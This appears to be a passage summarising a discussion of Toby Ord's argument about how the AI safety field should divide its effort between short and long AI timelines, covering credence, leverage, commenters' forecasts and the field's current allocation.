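The best share to spend on short timelines changes gradually with credence in them, so there is no break-even point at which the whole community should change sides. Moving from a credence of 39% to 41% changes the best share by about two percentage points. Someone who can't choose between the two strategies can still reject a very lopsided split. With equal leverage and a credence of 20–60%, maximality permits any share between 20% and 60%, but it rules out spending 5% or 90% on short timelines, because a more balanced split would be better at every probability in the range.

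The commenter who wanted to avoid deferring too much accepts many of Ord's points but still thinks most people should focus on short timelines. They give a 25% chance that AI research will be fully automated within two and a half years and a 50% chance within five. Taking other experts' views into account widens their forecast and moves its median later, but they say it also raises their probability of very early arrival. They also think short timelines have more leverage. With a 50% credence and twice the leverage, the best share for short timelines would be two-thirds.

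This reply is compatible with a broad forecast. Its strength depends mainly on the claim about leverage, which has much weaker evidence than the claim about dates. The commenter also acknowledges that work on improving the future after AI arrives may have more leverage on long timelines, though they don't currently think it does.

Another commenter disputes Ord's suspicion that the field already concentrates on early AI. They argue that much research on problems other than controlling AI assumes there will be many years to use the results, and that researchers rarely ask how to solve those problems if AI comes soon. This commenter would put more effort into delaying AI, because researchers are less likely to make it safe if they have less time.

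Ord says he doesn't know how the field divides its work, and neither commenter offers a count. The current division matters to anyone deciding what to work on next. If the best share for short timelines is 40% and they already receive 60%, an extra person with no special advantage should work on long timelines, even if she thinks early AI is more likely. If short timelines receive only 20%, she should work on those, even if she expects AI to arrive late.
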